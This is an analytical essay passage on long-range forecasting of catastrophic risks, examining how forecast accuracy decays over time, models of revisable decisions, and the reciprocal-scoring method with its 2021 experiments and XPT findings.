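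The square root makes accuracy fall quickly at first and then more slowly. With *d* at 0.75, forecasts lose a quarter of their accuracy in the first year but less than 3 percent of what remains between years 25 and 26. Karger and colleagues cite research in which accuracy declined in roughly this way, though they call the literature less helpful than ideal. The shape of the decline matters as much as the value of *d*. If accuracy fell by a constant 10 percent a year, 7 percent would be left after 25 years, instead of the 59 percent in the table.

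The results from 1988 and 1997 give a rough idea of what a measured *d* might be. If accuracy means the AUC's distance above 0.5, the border forecasts kept 69 percent of their five-year accuracy at 25 years, which fits a *d* of about 0.88. If it means the lead over the baseline in Brier score, they kept a little over a third, which fits a *d* of about 0.7. The nuclear experts' AUC fits a *d* of about 0.99. *d* therefore depends on the subject and on how one measures accuracy, and none of these figures comes from forecasts of extinction.

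Tetlock and colleagues fitted a different curve to their scores and extended it to 100 years. On that curve, just after 50 years border forecasters would do no better than if they said 50 percent to everything, while proliferation experts would still do better at 100. Saying 50 percent to everything is a very poor strategy for rare events, so the prediction for the experts is less encouraging than it sounds. At 25 years the strategy scores 0.25 on borders, while the baseline scores 0.17 and the forecasters 0.15. On the same trend, the border forecasters would fall behind the baseline long before they fell behind the 50-percent strategy.

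The formula also assumes part of what the 2022 proposal needs to prove. If all forecasters share the same *d*, whoever is most accurate at one year is still the most accurate at 78, by the same ratio. If *d* varies between forecasters, the order can change. Suppose Anna starts with an accuracy of 0.6 and a *d* of 0.75, and Ben with 0.4 and 0.9. Ben overtakes her after about five years. The British institute's growth forecasts and the statistical models switched places in the same way, and an organiser who had scored only the first year would have had no reason to expect it.

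### Replacing long forecasts with a series of short ones

Karger and colleagues would keep running tournaments even if accuracy falls quickly, because governments that can change course may manage with a series of short-term forecasts. They base this argument on an economic model by Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*.

In the model, a decision-maker chooses a level of some activity in each period, such as the rate of a tax. The best level changes over time, and she doesn't know exactly how. In each period she pays two costs. One is half the squared distance between her choice and the best level. The other is the cost of changing her mind, which is

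(α / 2) × (new level − old level)²

where α measures how expensive change is. Because the cost depends on the square, sudden changes are expensive. A single jump of 10 units costs 50α, while ten steps of 1 unit cost 5α in total. A long-range forecast is valuable because it lets her start early and move gradually.

In each period of Millner and Heyen's model, a decision-maker receives new forecasts for all later periods. Nine years from now, a sharper forecast will replace today's vague forecast of conditions in ten years. If change cost nothing, she could wait for the sharper one. Millner and Heyen find that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy, even when change is expensive, she cares a great deal about the future, and the distant future is very uncertain.

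This result is a good reason to forecast for 2030 even though 2100 is uncertain. But it holds only for decisions that people can revise. Farmers can choose their crops only once, at the start of the season, so they need a forecast for the whole season, as the American Economic Association notes in a summary of the research.

The model also assumes that the best levels in different periods are independent, so news about one period gives no information about another. Millner and Heyen need this assumption to separate the value of short forecasts from that of long ones. But real dangers usually persist. A weapon that exists in 2030 will probably still exist in 2040, so a short-range forecast can also provide information about later years. This would tend to strengthen the case for short forecasts.

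### When forecasts would be most useful

Karger and colleagues combine the two ideas in a second formula, in which the usefulness of a forecast is its accuracy multiplied by the speed of its delivery. By speed they mean how much time it leaves for action, which they estimate as

log(√(1 + years)) + 0.1

With base-10 logarithms, this rises from 0.1 for an immediate danger to about 0.95 for one 50 years away. The table sets short-run accuracy at 1.

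| Years ahead | Speed of delivery | Usefulness if *d* = 0.75 | Usefulness if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Karger and colleagues put the most useful forecasting range at 5 to 10 years if accuracy falls quickly and 20 to 40 years if it falls slowly. With the slower decline, usefulness hardly peaks, since a forecast for 50 years ahead is about as useful as one for 10. They label the curves hypothetical, and a small change in either formula could move the best range by decades.

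They suggest that humanity's survival may be better viewed as a series of 5-to-10-year challenges than as a single century-long one. If so, near-term accuracy would be valuable in itself, and whether it carries over to 2100 would matter less. This view fits three kinds of danger poorly.

In the economic model, a decision-maker who has a bad period because of a bad forecast can try again in the next one, but after extinction there is no next period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and that short-range warnings allow governments to prevent nine out of ten of these disasters. The risk over 78 years falls from 54 percent to 7.5 percent, which is still large, because governments have to succeed every time. A long-range forecast that persuaded them to remove the source of the danger could be worth having even if it was much less accurate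 than the warnings.

Some decisions also become irreversible long before the harm occurs. If scientists publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, no government can withdraw them when next year's forecast looks worse. The model doesn't account for such decisions, because it always treats the penalty for changing course as finite.

Karger and colleagues recognise that remedies work at different speeds, but their formula uses the same speed curve for every danger. A ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous might reduce risk within months, while money for AI alignment or carbon capture could take much longer. If a remedy takes 15 years, a perfect forecast five years ahead comes too late, and its usefulness is zero instead of 0.49. The government has to act on 15-year forecasts, which on the assumed values keep 33 to 67 percent of their short-run accuracy.

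Governments can partly avoid this by dividing a slow remedy into stages. They might pay for the design of a vaccine factory now and decide whether to build it after the next few forecasts. The 15-year forecast then matters less, though they still have to decide whether the design is worth paying for.

A false alarm in a missile-warning system could start a nuclear war within minutes, possibly with no sign of it in the previous year's news. A good forecaster might therefore give the same low probability every January, including in the year of the war, and the government would see no change in the forecasts to react to.

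It would have to rely on permanent precautions, such as slower launch procedures, and use an estimate of the yearly risk to decide how much to spend on them. An accurate one-year forecast is enough for that, but even 78 years without a war would favour an estimate of 0.1 percent a year over one of 1 percent by only about 2 to 1.

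## Scoring long-run forecasts by predicting other forecasters

Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict one another's answers and learn within days how close they came. Karger and colleagues assumed the slower of two rates of decline for these forecasters.

### How the scoring works

The procedure has three steps:

1. Organisers recruit people with excellent short-run records and randomly divide them into two teams that don't communicate.
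2. Members of each team research and discuss the question, and each person predicts the median of the other team's forecasts.
3. Organisers calculate both medians and pay each person according to the squared distance between her answer and the other team's median.

Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and the second team's median answer is 300 million. A member of the first team who answered 250 million was off by 50 million, and one who answered 100 million was off by 200 million, so the latter's squared error is 16 times as large. Both could learn their errors the same week instead of waiting a century.

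Karger and colleagues also propose "shadowing", in which forecasters give two answers to every long-run question: their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's estimate. An expert who thinks everyone else is wrong can say so in the first answer, but only the second can be scored promptly.

A prediction about opinion is easy to mistake for a prediction about the world. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) announced a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. A commenter on the announcement objected that a report on the panel had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote, her chance of winning is not 55 percent. The Institute then changed the report's wording.

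### Why honest effort might pay

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar game, a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose. A reader who wants to win has no reason to pick the face she finds prettiest. Reciprocal scoring is useful only if forecasters don't set aside their own judgment in the same way.

The hope is that teams trying to predict each other's forecasts will settle on the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

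*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. An equilibrium is a set of answers in which no forecaster could win more by changing only her own. All three answering 0 is an equilibrium, and so is all three answering 100 million, so the game can reward forecasters for making little or no effort.

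The paper rules out the lazy equilibria with two main assumptions. The first is that Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does. The second is that everyone believes people who work hard will arrive at the same answer, which economists call a common prior. If the prize is also large enough to be worth the effort, Karger and colleagues say the only equilibrium left is for all three to answer 500 million.

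That conclusion is slightly too strong. If Anna answers 500 million while Bob and Charlie answer 100 million, nobody wins, and Bob can't win by switching alone because Charlie still won't match. This is also an equilibrium by the paper's definition, though a fragile one.

For real tournaments, the paper recommends scoring forecasters against the other team's median, and one diligent forecaster offers even less protection in this version. If each team has one Anna and eleven people who do a quick search, both medians are 100 million and the eleven get the best scores. For the method to work, most people on each team have to work hard, or at least expect the others to.

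The common prior is also hard to defend for extinction, since months of argument in the XPT left specialists and superforecasters far apart.

A second model in the paper gives each forecaster two motives, a wish to be right, with strength α, and a prize for being close to the average forecast, with strength π. Her best answer is

[α × (her estimate of the truth) + π × (the average she expects from others)] / (α + π)

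The model assumes that everyone's information is noisy but unbiased. A forecaster's best estimate of the truth is therefore also her best guess about what others will say, so she reports it. Working harder brings her closer to both the truth and the others' forecasts, so a larger prize for matching those forecasts encourages more effort. Organisers can't reward accuracy about 2100 directly, because they can't yet observe the outcome.

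A forecaster who thinks the others are biased cannot give one answer that both states her own belief and predicts theirs. Suppose an expert believes the risk of extinction from AI is 3 percent and expects superforecasters to say 0.38 percent (the XPT medians for the two groups). If the prize for predicting the superforecasters matters three times as much to her as being right, her best answer is (3 + 3 × 0.38) / 4, or about 1 percent, which neither she nor the superforecasters believe.

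In 2022 Karger and colleagues acknowledged that the method fails if forecasters can guess the other team's opinions from a stereotype. They recommended using superforecasters, whose accuracy on many subjects gives others little reason to expect a bias. This protection is now weaker for questions about extinction, because the Forecasting Research Institute published the superforecasters' median forecasts in 2023, and a forecaster who wants to match a similar panel can look up its likely answer.

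Forecasters might also ignore information they think the other team lacks, such as a brilliant article in an obscure language. Karger and colleagues reply that in a team of 50 people who each have a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This helps only if the finder persuades her teammates, since one person's forecast can hardly move the median. Organisers can discourage laziness by requiring visible contributions to team debates and having judges grade people's reasoning. They can also keep membership anonymous or use more than two teams, which makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to coordinate their answers.

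### The experiments of 2021

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve on the last day of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave illogical answers.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the control group only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average (lower is better).

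| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error of full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups' best guesses were almost equally accurate, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). When the measure also included people's estimates of how low or high the answer might be, reciprocal scoring improved accuracy over the control group by about two-thirds as much as ordinary scoring did, and the shortfall was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The two groups spent similar time on the survey, about 44 minutes with reciprocal scoring and 41 with ordinary scoring.

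Participants mostly seem to have given their own best guesses, as the theory predicts. The reciprocal group's median forecast for the number of earthquakes on 30 June was 133, much closer to the 130 of the group scored on outcomes than to the superforecasters' 180.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people about as well as ordinary scoring over less than four weeks. But the superforecasters in the panel could win prizes for being right about the outcomes, so the forecasts that participants were trying to predict were themselves tied to real outcomes. With a question about 2100, nobody on either team expects to have their forecast checked against the outcome.

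The second study was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under 13 hypothetical policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies similarly by how many deaths each would prevent in 2020 (rank correlation 0.83). But both teams could read the same news and epidemiological models, so they would probably have agreed somewhat even if those sources were wrong.

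Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to ranking a three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies, as the two teams combined had done. Karger and colleagues point out that their version of the order was stricter than most that American governments adopted.

The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave a 5 percent chance of more than 300,000. Almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of 2021.

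In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by 15 percent on average. Seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. So even some proven forecasters played the game Keynes described, though they apparently didn't shift their answers by much.

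### Whether these forecasts stay accurate for longer

Karger and colleagues expected a slower decline because people who know they will be scored soon should be more careful and less prone to the theory-driven forecasts of Tetlock's "hedgehogs".

The prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. The 2021 experiment compared the two kinds of scoring at a single short horizon. A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to the two kinds of scoring, ask each group about events one, three, five and ten years away, and compare how quickly their accuracy declined with the length of the horizon. The first useful results would take several years.

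Quick feedback can also achieve only so much, because someone who predicts a panel's median perfectly is exactly as accurate as the panel. If the panel knows almost nothing about 2100, forecasters can earn perfect scores while knowing just as little. Reciprocal scoring could slow the decline in accuracy only by making the panel think more carefully, and long-range forecasters may not lack careful thought.

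### Who predicted the others best

In a large trial of the idea, XPT participants predicted one another's forecasts. This let the organisers measure intersubjective accuracy, or how closely a person predicts what other forecasters believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Its announcement doesn't give the size of the difference, so the finding doesn't show how much a government should lower its own estimate.

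One interpretation is that these people have better judgment. To predict others well, a forecaster has to understand arguments she rejects and notice when her own view is unusual, and both habits probably help with ordinary forecasting. In 2022 Karger and colleagues cited work by Atanasov and Himmelstein in which intersubjective measures helped identify talented forecasters. In the published account of the XPT, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk, which also fits this interpretation.

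The other interpretation is that low estimates were closer to what most people in the tournament thought. People tend to assume that others agree with them, so those who hold a common opinion predict the group well without special skill. Many of the experts also belonged to circles where worry about extinction is common, and they may have assumed the whole tournament thought like their friends. If so, they misjudged the other forecasters' opinions but could still be right about AI.

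How organisers measure error can strengthen this effect. Suppose the group's median estimate of some risk is 1 percent. A relaxed forecaster predicts that the median will be 0.1 percent, and a worried one predicts 3 percent. The relaxed forecaster is off by a factor of ten and the worried one by a factor of three, but in percentage points the relaxed forecaster is closer, missing by 0.9 rather than 2. A score based on percentage points would favour people with low estimates even if they understood the group less well.

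Researchers could separate the two interpretations by repeating the exercise in a group where most people give high estimates. If the best predictors there also gave high estimates, closeness to the majority would be the better explanation. Researchers could also check whether people whose estimates were far below the XPT median predicted others' forecasts as badly as people whose estimates were above it by the same ratio.

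The most direct check would be whether intersubjective accuracy in 2022 predicted real accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of those results doesn't report this comparison, but it does report that real accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. This is slight evidence against the first interpretation, because if low estimates came from general forecasting skill, we would expect the more accurate participants to give lower estimates.

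Knowing how intersubjective accuracy and real accuracy each correlate with low estimates isn't enough to tell us how they correlate with each other. If intersubjective accuracy had a correlation of 0.4 with low estimates, and real accuracy had none, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy could still be anywhere from −0.92 to 0.92. The Institute would have to calculate it from the participants' scores.

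### Errors that everyone shares

A reciprocal score depends only on the difference between a person's forecast and the other team's median. If a shared mistake raises every forecast by five percentage points, the differences and the scores stay the same. Two teams that agree on 6 percent score the same as two teams that agree on 1 percent, whatever the true risk is. Recruiting more forecasters would reduce random noise but not the shared mistake.

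Reciprocal scoring could give the more accurate forecaster the worse score, as one of the XPT's AI questions illustrates. Suppose the organisers had used it for the question of whether AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the superforecasters' 2.3 percent as the target. In 2022, a forecaster who said 50 percent would have scored very badly and one who said 2.3 percent would have scored perfectly. After AI reached gold level in 2025, their Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been 0.50 and 1.91. The organisers could discover this mistake after three years, but they would have to wait until 2100 to discover a similar mistake about extinction by that year.

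Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call intersubjective scores a "silver standard". They would trust these scores only where the scores reduce noise or bias, or help predict events that researchers can check. For extinction, those events would have to be early-warning indicators, so the doubts about how indicators relate to extinction apply here too.

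Organisers can expose some errors by choosing groups that disagree. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. If the schools gave different answers, at least some must be wrong. But the disagreement wouldn't show which ones were wrong, and comparing the schools wouldn't expose a mistake that all four made.

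Reciprocal scoring also depends on the inference it was meant to support, from short-run accuracy to long-run accuracy. Organisers choose the panel for its accuracy on short-run questions, so participants have reason to treat its median as a stand-in for the truth only if that accuracy carries over to questions about 2100. If it doesn't, participants still get their scores within days, but the scores measure how well they predict a group with no special knowledge of the subject.
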